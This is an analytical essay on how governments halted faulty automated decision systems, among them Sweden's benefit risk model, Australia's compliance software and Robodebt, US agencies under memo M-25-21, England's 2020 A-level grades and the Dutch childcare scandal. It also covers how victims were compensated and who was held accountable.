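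In June 2025 Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened a case on how the agency used personal data to select these claims and whether doing so complied with the GDPR. IMY asked specifically about any use of AI. The agency replied on 5 September that it had used a machine-learning risk profile but had withdrawn it a little over a month earlier. It said it had no plans "for the time being" to use the profile again for this benefit. The withdrawal came about seven years after the inspectorate's warning, about eight months after the journalists' report and within about two months of the regulator's first questions.

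The timing suggests that the regulator's case influenced the agency, but the agency may already have been planning to replace the model. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), the two-page decision that closed the case on 18 November, does not explain why the agency stopped using the model or how it has selected claims for investigation since.

IMY concluded that there was no reason to investigate further, noting that the data processing it had meant to examine had ended and that the agency had no current plans to resume it. It did not rule on whether the model had been lawful, made no finding on discrimination, and issued no order about the parents the model had selected.

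The closure saved IMY the work of analysing a model that was no longer in use. But a data protection authority can also examine past conduct, and other Swedish agencies would have learned from a ruling whether they could use similar models. Parents who want to challenge an old investigation now have to establish for themselves how the model worked and whether it broke the law, without the information a regulator could have demanded. The withdrawal of the system ended IMY's investigation, though whether operators can generally avoid accountability by quietly withdrawing a system is a wider question.

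The agency's statement also leaves it considerable freedom. It covers one profile and one benefit, and the agency said only that it has no plans for the time being, which does not bind it later. If the agency introduced a similar model next year, IMY would have to open a new case and would have no earlier ruling on this model to rely on.

### Australia: the Targeted Compliance Framework

Australians who receive unemployment payments usually have to look for work, attend appointments and complete other activities, which the government calls mutual obligations. Since 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised people who don't meet them. Its software records missed obligations and can suspend a payment until the person gets back in touch. After repeated failures, a person can lose part of the payment and eventually all of it. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations runs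 the framework, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, handles the more serious penalties.

The framework's software follows fixed rules and does not need to predict anything. It failed because it kept applying an old rule after parliament changed the law in 2022. Suppose a woman who had already missed several obligations missed another appointment. An official first decided whether she had a reasonable excuse. If she did not, the new law required the official to decide whether to cancel her payment at all. The official could decide against it because she had children and no savings, for example. But once the official recorded the failure, the software cancelled the payment automatically, without anyone making the second decision.

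The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, found that the software had prevented officials from exercising this discretion. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, officials had not intended the new law to require changes to the computer system, and they wrongly assumed that the law's drafters knew how the software worked. The cancellations affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024.

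Nobody noticed the problem for 17 months, until outside lawyers advising the department on another matter pointed it out in September 2023. A royal commission had reported on Robodebt, Australia's unlawful automated debt scheme, two months earlier, so officials had good reason to take the warning seriously. Yet the department did not pause the cancellations until July 2024, almost ten months later. If the cancellations were spread evenly over the whole period, about 350 of the 964 people lost their payments after the warning.

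The department could stop cancelling payments without needing a fallback process like the one in the Netherlands. People would go on receiving money while lawyers worked out what the law required, and no queue of applicants would form as it had in Arkansas. The government would also keep paying some people whose payments an official would have cancelled after considering their circumstances, but it could bear that expense far more easily than a jobseeker could bear a month without income. A lack of alternatives therefore cannot explain the ten months.

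The department later paused decisions to reduce payments as well, but the rest of the framework continued to run. People still had mutual obligations, and the software could still suspend their payments when they missed one. A suspension is less serious than a cancellation because people usually get the money back once they meet the requirement, but it can leave them unable to pay the rent on time.

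The continued suspensions are harder to defend because the fault was not limited to cancellations, and pausing those did not make the system's other functions more reliable. A June 2025 review by the consultancy Deloitte found that the computer system had become increasingly unstable, which made wrong decisions about jobseekers much more likely. Reviewers have identified five IT errors in the system, the earliest from 2018. A legal safeguard meant to ensure fair treatment of jobseekers who use digital tools had still not been put in place more than three years after it became law.

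When the Ombudsman reported in August 2025, 13 months after the pause began, cancellations had not resumed. The department was reviewing whether all its decisions under the legislation matched the law, which included finding out which steps it had automated. The Ombudsman was also preparing a second report, on how officials make these decisions. Programmers can add the missing step to the software, but officials also need the time and information to use their discretion. Otherwise they may click through a new screen without making better decisions.

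### Comparing the three halts

| | OxRec | Swedish risk model | Targeted Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | June 2020 | 2018 | September 2023 |
| Halt | 12 February 2026 | Around the end of July 2025 | July 2024, for cancellations |
| Time between them | More than five and a half years | About seven years | Almost ten months |
| Official finding before the halt | Inspectors' report, complete in December 2025 | Inspectorate's criticism in 2018, but no ruling on legality | Legal advice; the Ombudsman reported a year later |
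| What replaced it | Officers' own assessments, with checks such as a colleague's review | Not stated in the regulator's decision | No cancellations, so payments continue |
| Latest known status | Paused, with a restart planned | Withdrawn, with no plans to resume as of September 2025 | Cancellations paused and suspensions continuing as of August 2025 |

The long delays in the Netherlands and Sweden followed complaints about discrimination, which the operators disputed. The Australian department faced a legal objection that was much harder to dispute, because the law required someone to make a decision and nobody was making it. This may partly explain why the department acted sooner, although three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

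The public learned by far the most from the Dutch pause. Anyone can read which formulas were wrong, how the inspectors estimated the effect and what the service has to repair, and use this to judge a future restart. But the inspectors took months to complete and publish their report, and the service kept using OxRec in the meantime. The Swedish agency stopped its model much sooner after the regulator began asking questions, but no regulator has established whether the model was lawful. An authority could get both advantages by asking for an immediate halt and still finishing its investigation.

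The partial pause in Australia stopped the most severe penalty without disrupting payments. This is a sensible first step when officials know which function is faulty, but it may reduce the pressure to examine the rest of the system, where a less visible fault may affect many more people. A suspended payment attracts less attention than a cancelled one, but the software can suspend payments after a single missed appointment.

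## What happened when US agencies were told to stop AI that failed minimum rules?

The Dutch, Swedish and Australian agencies each decided for themselves when to stop. The US government instead gave every federal agency a year to bring its riskiest AI up to minimum standards or stop using it. This rule comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo known as M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president. Most of the memo urges agencies to adopt AI faster, but it kept many of the safeguards the Biden administration introduced in March 2024.

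### What M-25-21 requires

The rule applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memo lists uses presumed to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, benefit decisions, fraud detection, hiring, crime forecasting and risk assessments of immigrants. A use can qualify even if a person makes the final decision. Software that only follows rules written by people is exempt, so the memo would not have covered a system like Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which wrongly cancelled payments.

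For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions;
- write an impact assessment, have a colleague who did not work on the system review it, and have an official sign to accept the risk;
- monitor the system for errors and harm;
- train the staff who use it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer the people affected a prompt human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
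- collect feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this. If a high-impact use did not comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it. The memo does not define "safely". It allows an agency to restart a use once it complies, but if the agency can't adequately reduce the risks, it must stop the use permanently.

A US agency with no impact assessment is in breach of the OMB memo even if its model works well, because nobody has to prove harm. The same is true of formal faults under the EU's AI Act. But enforcement of the memo is weak. OMB can ask to see an agency's documents, but the memo sets no penalty and creates no rights for the public. Each agency judges its own compliance, whereas in the EU an outside authority can order a product off the market.

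### Three ways to avoid a halt

An agency can decide that an AI use presumed to be high-impact is not. An official notifies the agency's chief AI officer in writing, the agency publishes a summary of its reasons, and the seven practices no longer apply. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies had done this for 110 of the roughly 3,600 uses in the government-wide inventory published in April 2026. They usually argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for any decision. About 12% of all uses in the inventory were still labelled high-impact.

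That phrase is hard to apply. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasoned that the decision has its own justification if an official independently reviews the data and the AI's logic before adopting the result. But if a tool ranks 500 applicants and a manager carefully reads only the top 20 files, she has reviewed everyone she might hire, while the tool has in effect rejected the other 480 without anyone opening their files.

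Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question has a clearer answer, but the rules would then cover many harmless search tools. The EU court's test in the SCHUFA case, whether the score plays a determining role, might be a better compromise, because an agency can measure how often its staff depart from the score.

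Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

Finally, the chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer has to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Reclassification requires neither, which may be why agencies have used it far more often. FedScoop found hardly any waivers in use. One excused a document search tool at the Department of Energy's Los Alamos laboratory from independent review, although the department did not class the tool as high-impact and so didn't need a waiver.

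### What agencies reported in April 2026

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large public health system, had 215 of the 445 AI uses labelled high-impact across the government, according to Government Executive (2026). Many were not yet deployed. FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the AI risk management deadline and compared some of the answers with the published inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

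| Agency | What it reported or changed | What was unfinished or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Documented 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them | Why it pulled back the four |
| Labor | Said it had paused or stopped any use below the standard | Which uses, if any, it had stopped |
| NASA | Said it had removed non-compliant uses and had one compliant high-impact use | Monitoring and independent review of that use |
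| State | Said it had decommissioned nothing, though its inventory listed one high-impact pilot as retired | An appeal process for its other two high-impact uses |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses as not high-impact | Its reasons |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact | Some practices for its one deployed high-impact use |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to terminate anything | Which of its uses were high-impact |
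| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Did not reply or update their inventories | Whether they had complied |

Only the Department of Labor and NASA linked halts in AI use to the rule that agencies stop noncompliant AI, and neither named a system. The Department of Labor's statement would be true even if all its AI uses had met the minimum requirements.

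The Energy Department's reclassifications may well have been correct. Both concerned Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and using an assistant to draft emails doesn't determine anyone's rights. But the right label depends on how staff use the tool, which an agency can't know without checking.

### Homeland Security and the Hurricane Score

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had the most controversial systems and was months late. One system was Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to identify people by matching photographs and fingerprints to official records. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported in January that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, had been using the app since May 2025 without a finished impact assessment, a fail-safe or an appeal process. The app was still in use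 in April, and DHS had published nothing to show that the app now complied. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but the department had known about the deadline for a year.

When DHS updated its AI inventory in July, it had retired four uses since January, three of them high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. The best known was ICE's Hurricane Score. From February 2019, ICE used it to rate people living in the community while their immigration cases continued. Scores ran from one to five, and a high score meant the person might go into hiding. Mijente's *Automating Deportation* (2024), a campaign report, listed it among the tools that affected decisions on detention and electronic monitoring. Neither the person nor their lawyer would learn the score, according to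 Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security*.

The score had a design fault that Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, describes as a feedback loop. One of its inputs was how closely ICE was already monitoring the person. If an officer put one of two people with identical histories on stricter monitoring, that person's score would go up. The higher score would then seem to justify keeping or tightening the monitoring, even though the person's behaviour had not changed.

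ICE had retired the Hurricane Score by July 2026. M-25-21 may have been the reason, but that is only an inference. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, guessed that the score had not been useful. Campaigners had also criticised it since at least 2024, before the memo existed, and had gone to court for records about ICE's AI. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment, so it is unclear what officers use now, or whether ICE has reconsidered the monitoring of people with high scores.

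Agencies also routinely retire AI tools. About 9% of the uses in the government-wide inventory were already listed as retired before the deadline. If DHS's 51 high-impact uses followed the same pattern, four or five would have been retired without any new rule. DHS reported three. The comparison is rough, because the 9% covers all kinds of AI and may include retirements from more than one year, but three retirements are not enough to show that the deadline had an effect.

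ICE also retired a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' CVs. It had started using the tool in January 2026, while the "pre-deployment" testing was still under way, which made the tool an obvious candidate for a halt under the rule. Police1, citing NBC News, reported that an AI tool at ICE had mistaken applicants for experienced police because their CVs contained words such as "officer", and that recruits went to field offices without enough training. Those mistakes may be why ICE retired the CV-scoring tool, but it is not clear whether the report was about the same tool. OPM issued its advice on hiring a month after the July update, so an agency that wanted a similar tool now could probably argue that the seven practices did not apply.

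The third high-impact retirement was a Coast Guard camera system for finding people in the water. ICE moved its licence-plate tool, which had been operational since September 2025, back to pilot status. It gave no reason and deleted the entries on safeguards, all of which had read "in progress". Nobody outside the agency can tell whether agents now use the tool less or only the label changed. Customs and Border Protection, another part of DHS, gave no explanation for downgrading a tool that checks travellers' identities, and erased safeguard information it had published.

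One change went in the other direction. DHS reclassified a search tool used in airport security screening as high-impact and described its safeguards, but said an appeal process was not applicable. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, saw this as evidence that reclassification can work, but objected to the lack of an appeal process because the tool could contribute to someone being detained or prevented from travelling.

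### What federal auditors found

Large US agencies each have an inspector general, an internal but independent auditor. Three inspectors general have reported on AI uses that their agencies had failed to assess properly.

The VA's 90 documented uses did not include its two general chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which doctors and nurses were using for patients' records. The inspector general criticised this omission in June 2026, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* found that VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and left safety largely to the individual user. Yet the VA had classed another AI tool for writing clinical notes as high-impact, and an invented symptom in a patient's record is equally dangerous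 whichever program wrote it. FedScoop reported that the auditors also criticised leaders' emphasis on removing barriers to innovation, although most of M-25-21 instructs agencies to remove such barriers.

At the Department of Agriculture (USDA), auditors picked eight AI uses that might be high-impact and asked for the department's assessments. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) concluded that officials had not carried out or documented the required reviews, and that the department had missed the April deadline. The auditors did not recommend stopping any of the uses. The department promised to introduce an assessment template by 30 September, almost six months after non-compliant uses were supposed to end.

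Staff cuts may make the rules harder to follow. In October a USDA technology official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Human oversight is one of the seven practices, and OPM's exemption for hiring tools also depends on officials having time to review the AI's work.

The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact AI. In September its inspector general found that the agency's inventory omitted a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers disagreed. The inspector general seems right, since M-25-21 presumes that detecting fraud against government services is high-impact. The agency agreed to develop a better way to identify high-impact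 uses.

### Did the deadline work?

The best evidence that the rule had an effect is the documentation agencies produced. The VA filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed uses, and Labor published risk levels that had been missing from its previous inventory. An auditor or journalist can now compare those entries with what the agencies do. The rule also covered the whole government in a year, without requiring a lawsuit or an identified victim for each system. By comparison, the Idaho lawsuit took four years to establish that a single formula was unconstitutional.

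The VA, State and DHS together retired or pulled back at least nine high-impact uses, counting the licence-plate tool, or about 2% of the 445 in the government-wide inventory. No agency has publicly tied any of the nine to a failure to meet the minimum practices. The low number of halts could mean that agencies fixed their systems in time, which would be a success. Confirming this would require checking the quality of the tests and assessments, because a completed inventory field may describe a rigorous trial or a quick look at a few outputs.

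The deadline can be criticized because agencies judged their own compliance and faced no visible penalty when they failed. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked what had been happening between April and July with the DHS systems that had no published safeguards. Under the memo, DHS should have switched them off if the safeguards did not exist. A way to appeal was often among the missing safeguards, and a person wrongly flagged by one of these tools probably needs it more than any of the other six practices.

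An agency can also leave a system out of its inventory. Mackler reports that ICE was operating about 42 AI tools in May 2024, but only 23 were on the public list. Those figures predate M-25-21, but the USDA auditors found that the department still relied on staff to report their own AI uses and could not show that its list was complete.

On this evidence, the deadline did more to get agencies to describe their AI than to stop using it. OMB could strengthen the deadline without a new law by having someone outside each agency check the exemptions. The USDA auditors discovered that the department's reviews were missing by looking at only eight cases, and the 110 reclassified uses across the government are few enough for auditors to check them all.

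## What happens to the people already harmed and to those responsible?

Switching off a system prevents new decisions but leaves the old ones in force. A benefit refusal or a demand for repayment is the agency's decision, whatever software helped produce it, and it generally stands until an official or a court changes it. Someone who lost a disability benefit because of a faulty score does not get it back when the system is shut down. If the deadline for an appeal has passed, she may have no ordinary way to recover it.

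Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned a system after using it neither reconsidered its past decisions nor paid compensation. As far as they could establish, nobody reviewed the CVs that a recruitment tool had rejected or reopened past child welfare investigations. No owner in their sample compensated anyone for non-material harm such as distress.

### What it takes to correct past decisions

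The operator has to find the people affected, which may be impossible if it has deleted the scores or never recorded which cases the software was used in. It must also decide who has to prove that a decision was wrong. Then officials can reopen cases, repay what people lost and compensate them for the consequences, such as an eviction or an expensive loan.

The burden of proof largely determines how many people get a remedy. In a hypothetical case, a system makes 10,000 adverse decisions, of which 1,500 are wrong. If people have to apply for a correction and one in ten of those wronged does so, the agency corrects 150 decisions. If staff spend an hour reviewing each of the 10,000, they might find nearly all the errors, but the review would take six people about a year. Reversing every decision would correct all the errors immediately, but it would also benefit 8,500 people whose decisions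 were right.

### England's A-level grades

England reversed its algorithmic grading decisions wholesale in 2020. That year, because of the pandemic, the government cancelled A-levels, the school-leaving exams that largely decide university places. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in each subject. Teachers' estimates tend to be generous, so Ofqual used an algorithm to set the final grades. The algorithm kept the teachers' rankings but based the grades on those of earlier pupils at the same school, adjusted for the current pupils' past exam results. If nobody at a school had got the top grade in chemistry for three years, even an excellent chemist was unlikely to get it in 2020. In very small classes the teachers' estimates counted for more, which tended to help private schools.

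When the results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Pupils protested in the streets. Four days later the government and Ofqual agreed to give every pupil the teacher's grade, or the algorithm's if that was higher. The share of A and A* grades rose from about 28% to 38%, compared with 25% in 2019.

Exam boards could do this quickly because they had a list of everyone affected and already held a replacement grade for each pupil. Pupils did not have to prove anything, and they could not have proved much, because the exams that might have provided the evidence had never taken place.

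The reversal gave pupils with generous teachers an advantage over those with strict ones. It also meant that about 15,000 pupils rejected by their first-choice university now had the grades to get in, after universities had already given away places. The government lifted its limit on student numbers to make room, but some of these pupils still had to wait a year. Most of the damage could still be undone because only four days had passed, whereas a family that has spent four years repaying a false debt may have lost things that cancelling the debt can't restore.

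### Robodebt: how averaging created false debts

The Australian government introduced Robodebt in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the scheme used tax records that gave income over longer periods, often a whole year. The software spread the total evenly over the period and compared the result with what the person had reported to Centrelink, the benefits office. If the average was higher, the difference looked like undeclared income.

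An example with invented benefit rates shows how that goes wrong. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, or $26,000 in all, then stops work to study. For the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing, truthfully reports this and receives a benefit of $400 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly earnings above $200. The software spreads her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 each, enough to reduce her benefit to zero. She therefore appears to owe all 13 payments, or $5,200, although she owes nothing.

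Averaging income is accurate only if the income barely changes. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and around 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income through the year, according to research for the royal commission on Robodebt, summarised by the policy blog Austaxpolicy.

Deanna Amato, a local government worker, had also moved from full-time work to study. Centrelink wrote eight times to an address she had left, charged her a 10% penalty when she didn't reply, and put her debt at $2,754. It then took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87. Victoria Legal Aid, which brought her test case, points out that Centrelink could have asked her former employer and bank for the real figures, but did so only after she went to court. Centrelink then found it had overpaid her by $1.48. Amato was "stunned that it was recalculated so easily after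 I took legal action", she told Victoria Legal Aid (2019).

Her lawyers argued that Robodebt unlawfully reversed the burden of proof. The agency had started with an unreliable figure and left people to disprove it, in her case for earnings from 2012.

### The warnings, and how the scheme ended

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015 ministers received a minute advising that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards gave the opposite advice and didn't mention averaging. This account comes from the royal commission, which the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) quotes at length in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The commission considered that the scheme's cruelty and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017,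 and that the government should have dropped or drastically revised it then. The scheme ran for almost three more years.

Individual appeals to a tribunal corrected only 0.05% of robodebts, according to *The Automated Welfare State* (2023). The tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but each ruling helped one person, and someone with an identical debt might never hear of it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing the tribunal's significant first-instance decisions on benefits, giving anyone affected by an automated decision a clear route to review, and empowering a body to audit such systems.

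Unlike the tribunal appeals, Amato's case threatened the whole scheme. Her lawyers served their arguments on 11 November 2019. About a week later, news broke that the government would stop raising debts from averages alone. On 25 November, the government conceded that her debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund had all been unlawful.

### Refunds and two settlements

According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed debts of at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It refunded money and reduced debts to zero, and a 2021 class action settlement added $112 million. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this as interest, including legal costs. Divided among 381,000 people, it comes to less than $300 each.

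The royal commission, set up in 2022, changed the victims' position. In July 2023 it found that Robodebt had been "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that the prime minister repeated in a statement the same day (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). It linked at least three suicides to the scheme. It also published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen before the settlement.

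Those documents supported a claim for misfeasance in public office. An official commits this civil wrong by exceeding their powers when they know, or don't care, that they are doing so and that it will probably harm someone. Two members of the class action used the new evidence to seek an appeal against the earlier settlement. In 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, and Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026.

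Of that sum, $475 million is for compensation, although $35 million of it goes to the company that funded the litigation. People who repaid a wholly false debt, or more than they turned out to owe, can receive $1,750 without further proof. Others who received a robodebt can receive $1,000 if they show it caused them loss or harm. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which can lead to an award of up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. People who developed such an illness after a robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them can also claim.

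The awards for psychiatric harm go beyond anything Johnson and colleagues found in their sample, but claimants need evidence. One objector argued that people in severe hardship often couldn't afford medical help at the time and so have no records now. The option of $1,750 without proof meets part of this objection, though it doesn't help someone who became ill from worry but repaid nothing.

Unlike the 2021 payments, the new settlement also required people to register. About 116,000 did, roughly a quarter of the number who had received robodebts. Any compensation money left over returns to the government. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments for mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The government has also planned laws to stop tax and benefit rules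 from reducing the payments, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* puts the total for repayments and compensation at $2.4 billion. That figure seems to include about $1 billion in cancelled debts that the government had never collected. The government would then be paying at most $1.4 billion, more than half of which is refunds of money it had collected from people.

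### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, working parents receive a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. From about 2005 to 2019, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of them as fraudsters or made them repay far too much. Officials interpreted the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had missed a small part of her own contribution, or couldn't find a document, might have to repay the whole year's benefit. Over several years, this often added up to tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Officials also refused affordable payment plans to parents whose conduct they labelled deliberate or grossly negligent, often with little evidence.

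Software contributed at the start of this process. From 2013 the authority scored new applications with a risk model trained on past ones, and staff checked the applications with the highest scores. For several years the model used whether an applicant was Dutch as one of its indicators, which the Dutch data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. Staff didn't see why the model had selected a particular parent.

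The model influenced whom officials checked, but the law and the officials' habits turned small mistakes into ruinous debts. The model played no part in many victims' troubles. In one notorious case, a fraud team suspected a childminding agency and stopped the benefits of hundreds of its customers. A fairer model would have spared some parents an investigation, but parents investigated for other reasons would have faced the same demands for repayment.

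Some accounts confuse the childcare scandal with SyRI, a separate fraud detection system that a court in The Hague stopped. Johnson and colleagues list SyRI as their Dutch benefits case and write that the government paid €30,000 to families whom an algorithm had falsely accused. Those payments were for the childcare scandal, and the SyRI ruling awarded no compensation.

In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Days later the government promised each affected parent at least €30,000, whether or not the risk model had played any part. On 15 January 2021 the cabinet of Prime Minister Mark Rutte resigned.

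The flat payment avoided arguments about what each family had lost, but officials still had to decide who counted as a victim. Nearly 70,000 people had applied when registration closed at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 as victims. The large sum probably attracted many doubtful applications, which lengthened the wait for everyone. A $1,750 payment attracts fewer of these, but it would be far too little for a Dutch parent who had lost her home.

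Parents whose losses exceeded €30,000 can claim more through separate procedures. Many were still waiting in 2025, and the government was then aiming to finish by the end of 2027. These procedures cannot repair all of the harm. More than a thousand children of affected parents had gone into care, though nobody has established how many would have stayed at home if their parents had not been in debt.

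### Who bears the consequences

Ministers faced few lasting consequences. England's education secretary kept his job for another year, although within two weeks of the reversal the head of Ofqual had resigned and the prime minister had removed the department's top civil servant. In the Netherlands, Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister, his party came first in the March 2021 election, and he led the next government.

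Scott Morrison, the minister who took Robodebt to Cabinet, later became Australia's prime minister. The royal commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice about legislation had changed. SBS News' *Anti-Corruption Commission says two people involved in Robodebt engaged in corrupt conduct* reports that the country's anti-corruption commission cleared him of corrupt conduct in 2026. Morrison told AAP that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice and that the advice had been wrong. Failing to ask an obvious question is poor government but not necessarily corrupt, so the two findings are compatible.

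Australian officials faced more scrutiny than ministers but few penalties. The Australian Public Service Commission arranged an inquiry into 16 people. Twelve of them had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times, according to ACOSS, an umbrella body for welfare charities. Two former agency heads accounted for 25 of the breaches, but the commissioner could not sanction them because they had left the public service. Four people still in the service received penalties such as fines, demotions and reprimands, SBS reported. The royal commission had recommended changing the law so that officials could face a formal disciplinary finding even after leaving.

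The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people and found serious corrupt conduct by two. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, one had intentionally misled other officials while they prepared the 2015 proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission referred neither for prosecution, partly because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made to the investigators. This is a dilemma for inquiries, because victims need officials to explain what happened, but prosecutors may be unable to use the answers that help victims most. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that all the investigations recommended in the royal commission's sealed chapter were complete by April 2026. No prosecution appears to have followed.

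The public paid most of the cost. Beach thought it would have been easy to hold the Commonwealth liable for its officials' misfeasance, because they had been running a government programme for the government's benefit. Holding the state liable helps victims, since no official could pay $475 million. But the officials pay nothing towards that sum, and liability does little to deter an agency when the treasury covers exceptional costs. When the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, the money only moved from one part of the state to another.

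Nobody went to prison, but documents about what individual officials had known allowed the victims to get a second settlement several times larger than the first.

### Should vendors pay?

Johnson and colleagues argue that vendors usually escape liability. If only the operator pays, a vendor can keep selling a harmful product to other customers. They favour "distributed accountability", in which the vendor must also remedy the harm. A vendor knows the product best and can correct a fault for every customer at once. The threat of liability would also give it a reason to test the product before selling it.

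Vendors can reply that they don't decide how a customer uses a tool. A customer may apply it to the wrong population, set a harsh threshold or ignore the instructions. Johnson and colleagues cite the Arkansas settlement because the state paid all of it, but the case supports the vendors' side, since the state had cut people's care during their appeals despite repeated warnings. Vendor liability would also have done little in England, Australia or the Netherlands, where public bodies had designed the methods themselves.

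It would be reasonable to divide liability according to what each party controlled. The vendor would answer for coding errors, hidden test results and false claims about accuracy, and the operator for where and how it used the product. Under this division, the Arkansas vendor that mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy in the original formula would have owed compensation to the people whose care that error reduced. To spare injured people a long dispute over blame, the law could let them recover full compensation from the operator, which could then sue the vendor for its share.

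For products sold from 9 December 2026, the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. If an agency wrongly refused someone a benefit because of a vendor's faulty formula, and that was their only loss, they would still have to claim under other rules, usually from the agency.

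## What if the system is a general-purpose model or is still being developed?

Most of the systems described so far did one job for one operator, such as setting hours of home care. General-purpose models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Grok, can write software, summarise a patient's notes and edit photographs, and many businesses build the same model into their own products. Stopping the whole model because of one fault also stops all its harmless uses, so an authority has a stronger reason to restrict a single function.

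Some developers also let people download their models. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but once people have downloaded the weights, it can't disable the copies or even count them. A recall would mean little more than removing the files from download sites and asking people to delete their copies. Italy's ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, for example, keeps the company's own service off the Italian market, but people there can still run the DeepSeek models they have downloaded.

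A model still in training has no public users to complain about it and no public outputs for journalists to test. Usually only the developer knows what the model did, so the developer investigates itself.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Partly because of this, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, imposed an emergency ban ten days later. The Garante also doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for using personal data, and objected that it informed users poorly and didn't check their ages. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban and set conditions, including an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

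Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes how, within weeks, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people keep their data out of future training and introduced age checks. These changes improved the service but did not remove anything the model had already learned from people's data. The Garante later found that OpenAI had not carried out the media campaign, which was due after the service returned. A regulator has less leverage once a halt is over, so it should ask for the most important changes first.

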